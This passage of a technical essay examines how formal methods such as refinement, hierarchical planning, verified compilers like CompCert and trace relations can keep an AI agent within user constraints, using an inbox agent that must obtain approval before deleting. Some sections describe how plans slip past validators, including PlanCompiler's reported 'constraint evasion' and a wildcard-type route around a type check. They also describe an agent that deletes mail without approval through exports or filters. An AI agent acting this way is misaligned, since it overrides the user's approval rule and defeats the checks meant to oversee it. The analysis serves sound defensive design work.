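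The frame can provide some of the missing protection. Suppose the model includes a variable "sent" that records everything leaving the user's machine, and no frame contains it. The upload is then impossible. Unlike the inbox, this record only grows, so a program cannot change it and then restore it, and an unchanged final value means that nothing was sent at any point. Because a frame lists the variables a program may change, it protects every modelled variable that nobody thought to mention. However, the program can no longer send anything, so it cannot use a language model on another company's servers. Putting "sent" back into the frame with a condition on its contents would be less restrictive, but the way a program makes a choice that the specification leaves open may still reveal a secret.

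### A language model that proposes the steps

Programmers have mostly carried out refinement by hand, which is slow and requires training in logic. *Automated Program Refinement* (Cai, Hou and colleagues, 2025) presents Refine4LLM, a tool that uses a language model to do much of this work and theorem provers to check it. The most detailed account here is Cai's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Program Generation in the Key Phases of the Software Development Life* (2024), where the tool is called LLM4PR.

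The user supplies a formal specification. At each step the model chooses a law and writes any code the law calls for, and the tool works out the proof obligation and passes it to automated provers. If they prove it, the tool keeps the code and computes the specification for the next step. If the provers fail, the model receives the error message and possibly a counterexample, and tries again. After several failures the tool goes back one step and has the model try a different law. The tool also stores verified fragments for reuse and derives new laws from combinations that occur often, such as a law for traversing an array.

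Cai illustrates the benefit with square roots. GPT-4 and GitHub Copilot were each asked to find the square root of N within an error e, and both wrote a search that used N as its upper limit. This fails for N below 1, where the square root is larger than N. In the refinement, the first step must find x and y such that x² ≤ N < y². The provers cannot prove this for y := N, but they can for y := N + 1. The check catches the error before the model writes the rest of the program.

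The evaluation used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and EvalPlus, which has the same problems with over 80 times as many tests on average.

| System | Input | HumanEval solved | EvalPlus solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Description in ordinary language | 145 | 128 |
| GPT-4 | Description and formal specification | 148 | 142 |
| LLM4PR | Formal specification | 150 | 150 |

The tool's score did not drop under the harder tests, as one would expect of code that comes with proofs. On EvalPlus, it solved 22 more problems than GPT-4 working from a description. Simply giving GPT-4 the formal specification accounts for 14 of these, and the refinement procedure accounts for the other eight. On 50 larger problems with several parts, the fragment library raised the pass rate from 52% to 82% and reduced the average derivation from 21.4 steps to 5.6.

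According to the researchers' *Refine4LLM* page, the experiments used a GPT-4 version from January 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models could do with the same method. A stronger model proposes better steps, but those steps still have to pass the same checks by the provers.

In *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues gave models a narrower task, in which the developer chooses the laws and the model writes only the assignments and method calls at the ends of the derivation. The best of four models, a version of Claude, produced correct code for 46 of 57 specifications (80.70%). The prompt also lists which variables the model may modify, much like a frame. The model can still change other variables, however, so the check that follows has to cover them as well.

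Cai acknowledges that the tool sometimes accepts a loop without proving that it ends, that it handles only fairly simple data structures, and that the user has to supply the formal specification or check one that a model has drafted. The last limit matters most for constraints, because such a tool could certify the program that approves its own proposals if it were given the first inbox specification. With the corrected specification, its provers could not prove the step approved := proposed, and the model would have to try something else.

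## Refining goals into plans

In the refinement calculus, every outcome a program allows must be acceptable. Planning, the branch of AI that works out which actions lead to a goal, requires only that a plan have one successful way of reaching the goal. But such a plan may also allow ways of reaching it that the user ruled out.

Hierarchical planning divides the work into levels. The planner can expand a high-level action, such as "archive old mail", into any of several sequences of more detailed actions. It first looks for a plan made of high-level actions, then expands them until only primitive actions remain, such as calls to the delete tool. *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, Jason Wolfe's doctoral thesis, gives the example of earning a PhD, which may take millions of actions as small as reading a word or striking a key, far too many to find a plan by searching over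 them directly.

### Downward refinement

Bacchus and Yang's *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* models how much search a hierarchy saves. Suppose three actions are available at every step and the finished plan has nine steps. A direct search may have to go through 3⁹ = 19,683 sequences. If the planner first finds a three-step abstract plan and then replaces each step with three detailed ones, it solves four problems of 3³ = 27 sequences each, or 108 in total.

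This calculation assumes that the small problems don't interfere with one another and that the planner never has to revise the abstract plan. It doesn't need to if the hierarchy has the downward refinement property, which Bacchus and Yang introduced in 1991. This property means that whenever a concrete solution exists, the planner can expand every abstract solution into a concrete one without revising it.

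Many hierarchies lack this property because the abstract level leaves out details that matter. In the early planner Abstrips, for example, the abstract version of an action omits some of its preconditions. An abstract plan might move ten thousand messages to an archive folder, and the planner would detect only during expansion that the server has no space for them. Bacchus and Yang call the property a strong requirement that is "not often met in practice". *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 1995) counts it among ideal conditions that few real applications, if any, are likely to meet.

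When an expansion fails, the planner must return to a higher level and try another abstract plan. Bacchus and Yang model this with the probability p that an abstract plan can be expanded at the next level, where p = 1 corresponds to the downward refinement property. Search takes little computation when p is close to 1, and also when it is close to 0, because dead ends then show up quickly. At intermediate values, the computation rises sharply and can exceed that of planning without a hierarchy. In experiments with Abstrips and a related planner, abstraction sometimes slowed the search.

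Even the full downward refinement property does not guarantee a short plan. Bäckström and Jonsson constructed a problem with n conditions and two hierarchies that both have the property. The hierarchies differ only in the order of neighbouring conditions, but one leads to a plan of n steps and the other to a plan of at least 2^(n/2+1) − 2 steps. For n = 20, the first plan has 20 steps and the second has at least 2,046.

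If a planner works out the whole plan before acting, a failed expansion wastes only computing time. An agent that expands each step as it reaches it may already have sent or deleted messages when it finds that the next step is impossible. The downward refinement property would prevent this, but it guarantees only that some expansion exists, and that expansion may break a constraint.

### What an expansion may undo

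Craig Knoblock's ordered monotonicity gives more protection. A hierarchy is ordered monotonic if no expansion of an abstract plan can undo the effects of that plan. Bäckström and Jonsson give a sufficient condition that one can check by reading the descriptions of the actions, once each condition in the planning problem has a level:

1. All effects of an action are on the same level.
2. No precondition of an action is on a higher level than its effects.

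If the planner adds an action to establish a low-level condition, that action can change only conditions on the same level. Preparing for the action never requires changing any higher-level condition.

An abstraction hierarchy could protect a constraint if the condition "message m is on the server" is on its top level. Deleting m changes that condition, so the deletion has to appear in the most abstract plan, where a check can find it. An export that saves a copy of m and removes the original changes two conditions, and both have to be on the top level because conditions changed by the same action must share a level. This makes the top level less abstract. Knoblock's program Alpine, which builds such hierarchies automatically, merges conditions that have to share a level, so if most actions have many side effects, only one level may remain.

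The protection also covers only declared effects. If the description of the export action includes creating the new file but omits removing the original message, the hierarchy passes the test and the expansion still removes the message.

### Angelic and demonic choice

Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe proposed describing a high-level action h by its reachable set. Reach(s, h) contains every state in which some expansion of h can end if it starts in state s. They call this semantics angelic, because the agent itself will later choose the expansion and can choose one that suits it. If G is the set of goal states, the action can achieve the goal when

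Reach(s, h) ∩ G ≠ ∅.

The exact set is often too complicated to compute, so the planner uses a lower bound and an upper bound:

Reach⁻(s, h) ⊆ Reach(s, h) ⊆ Reach⁺(s, h).

If the lower bound contains a goal state, some expansion succeeds, and the planner can commit to the action before looking at any expansion. If the upper bound contains no goal state, every expansion fails, and the planner can discard the action. Otherwise, the planner has to look at the expansions to decide. A planner that accepts only high-level plans whose lower bound contains a goal state has the downward refinement property, because it has already established that a successful expansion exists.

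Under demonic choice, we assume the opposite, that whoever resolves an open choice may pick the worst option. Weakest preconditions treat a program's branches this way. The assumption is right for a customer who must accept anything a supplier builds that meets the specification.

An agent's choice of expansion is angelic for the goal, because the agent looks for an expansion that achieves it. For a constraint that plays no part in the choice, the user should assume that the choice is demonic. A high-level plan therefore has to meet two different conditions:

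- **Goal:** at least one expansion ends in a state where the goal holds.
- **Constraint:** in every expansion the agent might choose, the constraint holds in every state along the way.

A lower bound can prove that a goal is achievable, but it cannot prove that a constraint holds, because the states it leaves out may include a violation. Proving that a constraint holds requires an upper bound that covers the states an expansion passes through as well as those in which it ends.

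Clement, Durfee and Barrett (2007), in *Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination*, compute summaries of this kind. They annotate each high-level action with every condition that its expansions must or may require or change, including conditions during execution. Their CanAnyWay test checks whether a set of plans succeeds under every expansion, and MightSomeWay checks whether it might succeed under some expansion.

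In one example, three factory managers share machines and transports. If maintenance finishes before production starts, and production finishes before the inventory manager moves any parts, the managers can expand their plans in any way without a conflict, but only one of them works at a time. To work in parallel, they may have to rule out some ways of expanding their plans.

The universal test, CanAnyWay, is also easier to compute. The section *Threats on Summary Conditions* shows that it only requires comparing pairs of conditions, which takes time proportional to n²c² for n plans with c conditions each. An exact answer to MightSomeWay can require searching exponentially many schedules, so the planner uses an approximation. The relative ease of computing CanAnyWay is encouraging for preserving constraints, but the summaries are complete only if somebody has listed all the expansions.

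### An expansion that deletes

Suppose the inbox agent plans to archive all mail more than a year old, suggest deletions from the rest, wait for approval, and delete the approved messages. It can expand the action archive(m) in three ways.

| Expansion | Primitive actions | Approval constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Folder | Move m to an archive folder on the server | Kept |
| Label | Mark m as archived and hide it from the inbox | Kept |
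| Export | Save a copy of m to a file, then delete m from the server | Broken, since the user has not approved deleting m |

The abstract plan keeps the approval constraint, because its only deletion comes after approval. A person who reads the plan would probably accept it. All three expansions clear old mail out of the inbox, so a planner that considers only the goal has no reason to reject any of them. If the mailbox has reached its storage limit, the planner may prefer the export, which is the only expansion that frees space. If it chooses the export, the concrete trace contains delete(m) with no earlier approve(m).

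Some users would not mind, since they still have a copy of the message. As with the trash folder, whether this counts as a deletion depends on how one relates low-level events to high-level ones. Compiler correctness theorems also depend on this kind of choice.

Removing the export from the list of expansions solves the problem, but archiving then fails when the mailbox is full. Moving the archive step after the approval step also works if the user approves the exports, but the agent may have to ask about thousands of messages. The agent could also leave the plan as it is and check each primitive action against the constraint, but it may then discover halfway through that no permitted expansion works.

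### Carrying facts from one level to the other

Checking every expansion separately loses much of the benefit of planning at a high level. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) establishes when conclusions reached at the high level also hold at the low level. The situation calculus is a logic for describing change. A situation is a history of actions, and a fluent is a fact that can differ between situations. An action theory states the initial facts, when each action is possible and what it changes.

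A refinement mapping m assigns a low-level program to each high-level action and a low-level formula to each high-level fluent. It runs from abstract to detailed, the opposite direction from Abadi and Lamport's mappings. In the paper's example of a courier transporting a shipment, m maps the action "deliver" to "unload, then get a signature" and the fluent "delivered" to "unloaded and signed".

A model of a theory is one complete way the world could be that fits it. A high-level and a low-level model are bisimilar if one can pair their situations, starting with the two initial ones, so that for every pair:

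1. Each high-level fluent has the same truth value as its translation.
2. If a high-level action is possible, its program can run, and the resulting situations form another pair.
3. If the program can run, the high-level action is possible, and the resulting situations form another pair.

The high-level theory is a sound abstraction if every model of the low-level theory has a bisimilar model of the high-level theory. In that case, if the high-level theory implies that a plan is possible and achieves a condition φ, the low-level theory implies that some expansion of the plan is possible and achieves the translation of φ. Banihashemi and colleagues also prove that all complete expansions of a plan agree on every high-level fact. A planner can therefore expand each action separately without backtracking.

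Requiring the expansions to agree helps preserve constraints. Suppose the high-level theory of the mailbox includes the fluent "m is on the server". The folder expansion leaves it true but the export makes it false, so the theory is not a sound abstraction and cannot be proved to be one. If the high-level theory lacks this fluent, the proof can succeed even with the export included, because all three expansions agree that m is archived and out of the inbox.

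The pairs also link situations only before and after each high-level action, so a sound abstraction can include a program that deletes a message and restores it before the action ends. The remedy is again a permanent record, in this case a fluent that becomes true at the first unapproved deletion and stays true.

An abstraction is complete if, conversely, every model of the high-level theory has a bisimilar model of the low-level theory. The courier example is sound but not complete. Priority shipments are not allowed to take route B, and the low-level theory implies that this shipment has priority because it is marked express. The high-level theory doesn't specify whether the shipment has priority, so it cannot rule out a plan over route B that has no workable expansion. With a complete abstraction, an agent that finds no permitted plan at the high level could conclude that no plan built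 from its high-level actions is certain to work, and report this to the user instead of looking for a way around the constraint.

Proving soundness means showing that the initial facts translate correctly and that, after any sequence of expanded actions, the translated preconditions and effects match what the programs do. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) extends the approach to actions whose outcome the environment determines. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (2024) identifies mappings for which one can compute the high-level theory directly. Among other conditions, each high-level action must correspond to a single low-level action, which excludes the export.

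All of this requires a formal theory of the low level, which few people would write for their mail server. A language model might help. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce abstract versions of formal planning problems, for instance by merging "book a hotel" and "book an Airbnb" into "book accommodation". The model made almost no errors when it only had to drop a parameter, such as the view from the room. It made more when merging alternative actions or sequences, and it handled actions better than the fluents that go with them. The weakness with fluents matters here because a sound abstraction protects a constraint only through its fluents. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but their abstractions would still need a proof of soundness, which the experiment did not include.

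### Checks on plans that language models write

Some recent systems check a language model's plan before running it. In Harikumar (2026), in *PlanCompiler*, the model chooses steps from a registry of 25 prewritten operations, called nodes, and supplies their parameters. A validator then makes seven checks:

1. Every node is in the registry.
2. Every connection links nodes that are in the plan.
3. The output type of each node matches the input type of the next.
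4. The plan contains no cycles.
5. No node is left unconnected.
6. Every node after the first has exactly one input.
7. Every required parameter is present.

If the plan passes, ordinary code assembles a Python program from the nodes' templates without further input from the model. The model therefore cannot drop a constraint partway through the run, but nor can it respond to events the plan does not cover.

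PlanCompiler succeeded on 278 of 300 data-processing tasks, compared with 202 for GPT-4.1 and 187 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which both wrote free-form code. A task counted as a success only if all three runs succeeded without repairs. PlanCompiler used the small model GPT-4o-mini, so its lead came from the restrictions, not a stronger model. However, the tasks suited the registry, and an agent that can read error messages and try again would do better than the free-form baselines.

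The validator rejected nine of the 22 failed tasks because the types did not match. These tasks did not achieve their goal, but refusing to run is a safe result for a constraint. The other 13 passed every check and ran without an error. In these, the model was supposed to count records with a node that always names its result "count". Instead, it did the counting in a database query, which is free text that the validator does not inspect, and the result had the wrong column name. Harikumar calls this "constraint evasion", although the model may not have intended to evade anything, since the registry allowed it to count this way.

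One template contains a real case like the archive example. The SQLiteConnector node stores a table in a database, and its code replaces any existing table of the same name. The model chooses nodes by their names, descriptions and types, without access to the templates, so a step that appears only to save data can also delete existing data.

A registry of this kind could enforce part of the approval rule. Suppose the delete node accepts only the type ApprovedList, and the only node that produces this type asks the user. The type check would reject a plan that connects the proposals directly to the delete node. But PlanCompiler's current type rule includes a wildcard type that matches every other type, and its logging node both accepts and returns the wildcard. A plan could therefore send the proposals through the logging node to the delete node, and each connection would pass the check.

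*Agint* (Chivukula, Somasundaram and Somasundaram, 2025) takes a more gradual approach, moving each step of a workflow through six levels: TEXT, TYPED, SPEC, STUB, SHIM and PURE. A step begins as ordinary language, gains data types and then a specification, and ends as code that needs no language model. Preconditions, postconditions and behavioural constraints first appear at SPEC, but Agint can run a step at TYPED, before anyone has written its constraints down.

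Chivukula and colleagues state that moving a step up a level in Agint preserves its meaning, but a language model assists with these moves, without a proof that the meaning is preserved. When Agint turns a specification into a function outline, it uses only the neighbouring steps, which may not include the one where the user limited the task. Agint can restrict a workflow to a list of permitted tools, and it records side effects so that it can roll them back. A rollback may restore a deleted message, but it cannot undo what a recipient has learned from an email.

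Structural checks like these can establish something about each of the following constraints, but not the whole of any of them.

| Constraint | What a structural check can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| "Use only these tools" | The plan names only permitted tools | What a general tool such as Python does with the code it receives |
| "Ask before deleting" | Approval comes before the delete step, if the types distinguish approved messages from proposed ones | A deletion inside another step's code |
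| "Keep everything from this year" | The filter has a date | Whether it is the right date |
| "Let nothing from my medical messages reach anyone else" | The plan has no sending step, if the registry marks which steps send data | What a permitted email reveals |

Agint's types cannot help with the last row. The only types are text, numbers, true-or-false values and lists of these, so a diagnosis and a newsletter both count as text.

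In PlanCompiler, each node has exactly one expansion, its template, so a person could read all 25 templates and record what each may delete, overwrite or send. Checking a plan against those records would cover every expansion, apart from what the model writes into free-text parameters. PlanCompiler's seven checks do not do this. Agint, by contrast, lets a model write a step's code while the workflow is running, as coding agents do when they write shell scripts. Nobody can list those expansions in advance, so they can be checked only once the code exists.

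## Compiler correctness and what its theorems promise

PlanCompiler's templates and Agint's outlines turn a plan into a program, but nobody has proved that the program does only what the plan allows. Compilers have a similar task, since they translate human-readable programs into processor instructions. The compiler CompCert has such a proof, and a computer has checked it.

CompCert translates a large subset of the programming language C into assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* explains that proving the compiler correct was worthwhile because tools that verify programs almost always examine the source code, so a compiler bug can invalidate what they have proved. The inbox agent has the same weak point, because its tool calls may break a constraint even when the user has approved a plan that keeps them all.

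The first proof of a compiler dates from 1967 and covered only arithmetic expressions. CompCert extends the idea to 14 successive passes, each of which rewrites the program in a form closer to machine code. Leroy wrote the verified passes and their proofs in Coq (now called Rocq), a program that checks every step of a proof. Of the 42,000 lines, 14% define the compiler's algorithms, 10% define the meaning of the languages and 76% are proof. The work took about three person-years.

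### Which behaviours must match

Let S be a source program and K the code the compiler produces from it. S ⇓ B means that S can run with observable behaviour B. A behaviour includes the trace of inputs and outputs, and whether the run ends, continues forever or "goes wrong". A run goes wrong when it reaches an operation the language leaves undefined, such as reading beyond the end of an array.

*A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) defines each event in this trace as the name of an outside operation, the arguments the program supplied and the result that came back. For the inbox agent, a request for approval would be the event ask(m ↦ yes), where the program chooses m but only the user can supply the "yes". A program's operations on its own variables are not observable, so the compiler may rearrange them freely.

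The strictest requirement would be

S ⇓ B if and only if K ⇓ B, for every B.

Leroy calls this too strong to be usable. C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which to evaluate the parts of an expression, so K may have fewer behaviours than S. Compilers also remove useless computations. If S divides by zero and never uses the result, S goes wrong, but K may omit the division and run normally. The usable requirement is

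if S is safe, then K ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B, for every B.

Here "safe" means only that no possible behaviour of S goes wrong, not that S satisfies a safety property. Apart from this condition, the requirement is the trace refinement of action systems, which means that the detailed version does only what the abstract version allows.

A useful corollary follows. Let Spec be any condition on behaviours, and say that a program satisfies Spec if it is safe and all its behaviours meet the condition. Then

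if S satisfies Spec, K satisfies Spec.

The proof is short. If S satisfies Spec, then S is safe, so every behaviour of K is also a behaviour of S. Each behaviour of K therefore meets the condition and does not go wrong.

The corollary holds for every Spec, including conditions that nobody considered when proving the compiler correct. If somebody proves that a clean-up script follows the approval rule, the compiled script follows it too, even though the compiler has no information about approvals. This is useful for constraints because a translator that needed a list of them would protect only those on the list.

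A weaker requirement is that the translator preserve only a particular Spec. Leroy's example is the specification "print a prime number". If the source program S prints 7 and the compiled program K prints 11, K still meets the specification. This gives the compiler more freedom, but any change to the specification may require a new proof. Users often give agents this kind of freedom, since they rarely mind if the agent departs from its plan and still does the job. But the specification must then contain every constraint the user cares about, because nothing else in the plan is guaranteed to be preserved.

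### Proof by simulation

To prove a pass correct, Leroy relates the states of S to the states of K and shows three things:

1. The starting states are related.
2. If two states are related and S takes a step, K can take steps that produce the same events and lead to a state related to the new state of S.
3. If two states are related and S has finished, K has finished with the same result.

It follows by induction that K can reproduce the whole trace of S. The difficult part is choosing the relation. One of Leroy's passes fits a program's unlimited variables into the processor's few registers, so several variables may share one register. The relation requires a variable to equal the content of its register only if the program may still read the variable's current value, because requiring this of every variable at all times would rule out sharing. The pass identifies which variables may still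 be read before it assigns any registers.

Compaction also discards information to fit a limited space, but without first establishing that no later step needs it. A compiler can establish this because it can analyze the whole program, whereas an agent has not yet chosen its later steps.

K may need several steps to match one step of S, or none. If K needs none, S could run forever without producing events while K is stuck. Leroy rules this out by requiring a quantity that shrinks whenever S takes a step and K does not, and that cannot shrink forever. Proofs of liveness properties use the same technique.

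A simulation from S to K shows that K can do what S does. The theorem requires the converse, that S could have done whatever K does. In CompCert's case the first implies the second because K is deterministic. K has only one behaviour for given inputs, so that behaviour must be the one that matches S. A language model that samples its output is not deterministic, so for an agent, a simulation from the plan to the agent would show only that some run carries out the plan correctly. This is the angelic condition, which suits goals. To show that the agent preserves a constraint, the proof has to start from each step the agent might take and find a step of the plan that permits it, as a refinement mapping does.

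Proofs of single passes combine easily because the requirement, like refinement, is transitive. The condition that the program does not go wrong also carries over from one pass to the next, since a safe program compiles to a safe program. Leroy could therefore prove the 14 passes correct separately, with 1,500 to 3,000 lines of Coq for each, and combine the proofs.

Two proofs can be joined only if both use the same meaning for the language that connects them. Gernot Heiser, lead designer of the seL4 operating-system kernel, whose source code also comes with a proof, argued against using CompCert for this reason. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) quotes his objection that the kernel's proofs use a different logic and that CompCert may make different assumptions about C. Both theorems might then be correct and still not guarantee that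 the compiled kernel behaves as proved. The same could happen if one tool checked a plan on the assumption that "archive" means moving a message, and another turned the plan into code that exports and deletes it.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The first premise is that both languages have an exact meaning. CompCert's formal definition of C applies to the program's structure after the compiler has read the text, so the theorem does not cover mistakes in reading it. Monniaux and Boulmé describe a program that declares a four-byte array named t and, on the same line, a second array meant to be the same size. CompCert gave the second array three bytes because it used the size of a different t elsewhere in the program.

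Parsing is hard to prove correct because, as Leroy remarks, preservation of meaning is difficult even to define for a parser. A text hardly has a formal meaning apart from the structure the parser produces. The problem is greater for a user's request. "Clear out my inbox" has no formal meaning to compare a specification against, so no theorem about preserving meaning can cover the step from the user's words to a specification.

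The second premise is that S never goes wrong. If S can go wrong, the basic theorem guarantees nothing about the compiled program, just as a specification statement permits anything when its precondition is false. The C99 standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, and compilers exploit them to produce faster code. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a case from Google's Native Client, a system for confining untrusted code. After a routine cleanup of the source, the program shifted the number 1 by 32 places on a machine with 32-bit integers, which C leaves undefined. C therefore permitted any result, and the compiler turned a check that confined the untrusted code into an instruction that did nothing.

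A plan can have undefined cases too. The archive folder may not exist, or the user may answer "fine" when two lists of proposals are awaiting an answer. If the plan's language doesn't define the second case, an agent that deletes both lists has not departed from the plan. The remedy is to define every case, if only as "stop and ask".

Third, a verified compiler may report an error instead of producing code. Leroy counts a compiler as verified if any code it does produce is correct, so a compiler that reports an error for every program is verified, "although useless". Testing is needed to find out whether a compiler accepts the programs people want to compile. For preserving constraints, reporting an error is better than producing incorrect output, as with the plans that PlanCompiler rejected. But a guarantee that constraints survive translation is not evidence that the agent will clear the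 inbox.

CompCert's theorem also covers only code that CompCert compiled. Since version 2.7 the theorem has covered programs whose parts are compiled separately, but it does not cover calls to or from code produced by another compiler, let alone hostile code.

### Testing the proof

A study by Yang, Chen and colleagues provides independent evidence on how much such a proof is worth. They wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, and used it to test 11 compilers over three years. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the resulting versions, each of which printed a number computed from the final values of the program's variables. If the numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong, probably one whose result was in the minority.

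This works only if each program has a single correct result. Csmith therefore has to generate programs that avoid all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and do not depend on 52 other kinds of behaviour where the standard lets the compiler choose. It analyses each program while generating it and inserts run-time checks, for example to keep array positions within bounds.

The researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority. Every compiler they tested crashed on at least one valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. The GCC version that came with one release of Ubuntu Linux compiled a comparison so that 1 counted as greater than 255. Turning off optimisation, the usual precaution, didn't always help, because four of the GCC bugs and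 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisation off.

Such errors are nevertheless rare. In an experiment with a million random programs, the rate of wrong code was 0.0054% for GCC 4.5 and 0.0002% for LLVM 2.8, the newest versions tested. Testing and repair can evidently make a translator very faithful without proof. But this requires recognising wrong translations, which is possible with Csmith because each program it generates has only one meaning.

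CompCert did not escape entirely, but the location of its bugs is telling.

| Part of CompCert | What Csmith found |
|---|---|
| Front end, then unverified | Six bugs that silently produced wrong code, one of them in comparing −1 with a truth value |
| Formal description of the PowerPC processor | Two bugs that produced an instruction with a number too large for its 16-bit field, which the assembler rejected |
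| Verified passes in the middle | No wrong code |

Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the verified part to cover the conversions that had caused the front-end bugs. Yang and colleagues then used about six years of processor time to test the version under development in early 2011 and found no case where it generated wrong code. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle passes.

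Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, and comparing compilers cannot expose an error that they all share. The proof covers a much wider range of programs but depends on premises that it does not prove. The two methods complement each other, since testing exposed an error in one of those premises, the description of the processor.

Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed the bugs found since then and also located none in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, where unverified code expands some instructions and prints them as text. One bug in copying blocks of memory made the compiler silently produce wrong code for four kinds of processor.

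Some formal descriptions were also wrong about which registers an instruction overwrites. These errors seem not to have produced wrong code, but only because CompCert happened not to keep anything important in those registers. A developer could have added a common optimisation, proved it correct using the faulty description, and still ended up with a compiler that produced wrong code. An abstraction hierarchy has the same weakness if its description of an export omits the deletion.

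Framatome, a French maker of nuclear reactors, uses CompCert to compile software that shuts reactors down. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a chain that begins with a diagram of connected function blocks. One program translates the diagram into C, a separate tool checks the C code, and CompCert compiles it. The chain allows no human intervention after the diagram.

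Berard and Kreckel also report work that moves most of the expansion of memory copies into the verified part of the compiler, which makes the routines that copy input signals 1.64 times faster on average. Framatome's production chain does not yet include this change. Even with it, Berard and Kreckel expect the proof to supplement testing of the complete system, not replace it. They start from a much better position than an agent does, because a function block diagram is already an exact specification.

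### When the two levels have different events

CompCert's theorem compares like with like, since S and K have the same kinds of event. A plan and a mail service do not. A plan refers to approving and deleting messages, while the service offers calls to trash one message, delete a batch or create a filter. Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation*, extend the theorem to such cases. They use a trace relation, written s ~ t, which determines when a low-level trace t counts as carrying out a high-level trace s. A compiler is correct for this relation if

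for every trace t of K, there is a trace s of S with s ~ t.

If s ~ t means s = t, this is ordinary trace refinement. With any other relation, a property of S cannot simply carry over to K, because the two may not even have events in common. Abate and colleagues therefore define two translations of properties. If P is a property of high-level traces, the strongest property that every correct compiler guarantees for K is

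τ(P) = {t : s ~ t for some s in P}.

In the other direction, let Q be a property that one wants K to have. It is enough to prove that S satisfies

σ(Q) = {s : every t with s ~ t is in Q}.

Both guarantees follow from correctness. For every trace t of K, S has a trace s with s ~ t. If S satisfies P, then s is in P, so t is in τ(P). If S satisfies σ(Q), then s is in σ(Q), so t is in Q. Abate and colleagues also prove the converse, that a compiler that gives either guarantee for all properties is correct for the relation. A user who finds a relation hard to judge can therefore look at how it maps the properties they care about.

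**Undefined behaviour.** Since 2010 CompCert has had a second theorem, which covers programs that may go wrong. Its trace relation has s ~ t if the two traces are equal, or if s goes wrong after a sequence of events m and t begins with m. K must therefore produce the same events as S up to the undefined operation, but may do anything afterwards. To prove that K never deletes an unapproved message, one has to prove that S never does so and that S never goes wrong, because K could delete one after the undefined operation. The premise that S is safe thus reappears as part of σ(Q).

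The low-level language may also have events that the high-level one cannot express, such as a machine instruction that writes to the hard drive. Under this relation, such an event can occur only if S goes wrong.

**Running out of memory.** The programming language CakeML has a verified compiler whose theorem allows K to stop early. The theorem relates s to t if the traces are equal, or if t is an initial part of s followed by an event that reports a resource limit. Cutting a trace short cannot introduce an unapproved deletion, so this relation preserves the approval rule, but it does not preserve the requirement that every approved message eventually leaves the inbox. Abate and colleagues show that, for this relation, τ and σ both map safety properties to safety properties. But if Q forbids running out of memory, σ(Q) is empty, so no proof about S can establish Q.

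CompCert's proof assumes unlimited memory. Monniaux and Boulmé point out that because the proof treats every request for memory as successful, a verified optimisation could in theory remove a program's own check for a failed request, though they know of none that does.

An agent that stopped when its context window filled up would fit the CakeML relation, and the approval rule would be safe. An agent that uses compaction instead continues from a summary, and its later events need not match anything in the plan.

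### A filter that deletes

The relation can also connect one high-level event to several low-level ones. In Abate and colleagues' example, a program sends a nested pair of numbers in one step, while its compiled version sends the numbers one at a time. A trace relation for the inbox needs the same flexibility. Suppose this table defines it, so that s ~ t if replacing each event of t with its entry gives s.

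| Mail-service event | Plan events |
|---|---|
| ask(m ↦ yes) | approve(m) |
| trash(m) | delete(m) |
| batchDelete(m₁, …, mₖ) | delete(m₁), …, delete(mₖ) |
| createFilter(c), which deletes future mail that matches c | None |
| filterDelete(m), a deletion that the server makes because of a filter | None |

Let P be the approval rule for plans, which requires approve(m) before every delete(m). The guarantee τ(P) then forbids trashing a message without approval and requires every message in a batch to be approved before the batch call. An agent that archives by export, the case raised earlier, does not implement the plan correctly if the export trashes the original, because its trace then translates into one with a delete(m) that the plan does not contain.

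The last two rows look harmless, since creating a filter deletes nothing at that moment. But suppose that the user approves the deletion of a newsletter n from an online shop. The agent trashes it and, to keep the inbox clear, creates a filter for the shop's address. The next day a receipt r arrives and the server deletes it. The low-level trace is

ask(n ↦ yes), trash(n), createFilter(shop), filterDelete(r).

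The table turns this into approve(n), delete(n), which is exactly what the plan allows. An agent that always worked this way would be correct with respect to the relation, and the theorem would hold with no error in its proof, but the user would still lose a receipt they never agreed to delete.

The mapping σ shows the problem before the agent runs. Let Q be the property the user wants: no message leaves the mailbox without approval, regardless of what removes it. Every plan trace is related to some mail-service trace that starts with a filter deleting an unapproved message, because the table ignores both the filter and the deletion. Therefore σ(Q) contains no plan traces, not even the empty trace of a plan that does nothing, so no proof about a plan can establish Q under this relation.

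One fix is to translate filterDelete(m) as delete(m). The trace above then becomes approve(n), delete(n), delete(r), which the plan forbids, so the agent no longer counts as correct. σ(Q) is now P itself, so proving the approval rule for the plan is enough. However, the trace must now include what the server does after the agent finishes, possibly for months.

If nobody can record those events, the relation can exclude filters that delete by relating no plan trace to any low-level trace that includes creating one. An agent that uses such a filter is then incorrect, even if the user would have welcomed it.

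The second repair suggests a sensible default, which is to treat any call missing from the table as having no counterpart in any plan. A mail service may add calls after somebody has written the table, and under this default an agent cannot use a new call and remain correct until somebody has decided what it means. If missing calls translated into nothing instead, each new one could be a way around the approval rule. The default is less convenient, since even a harmless new search call would have to wait for an entry in the table.

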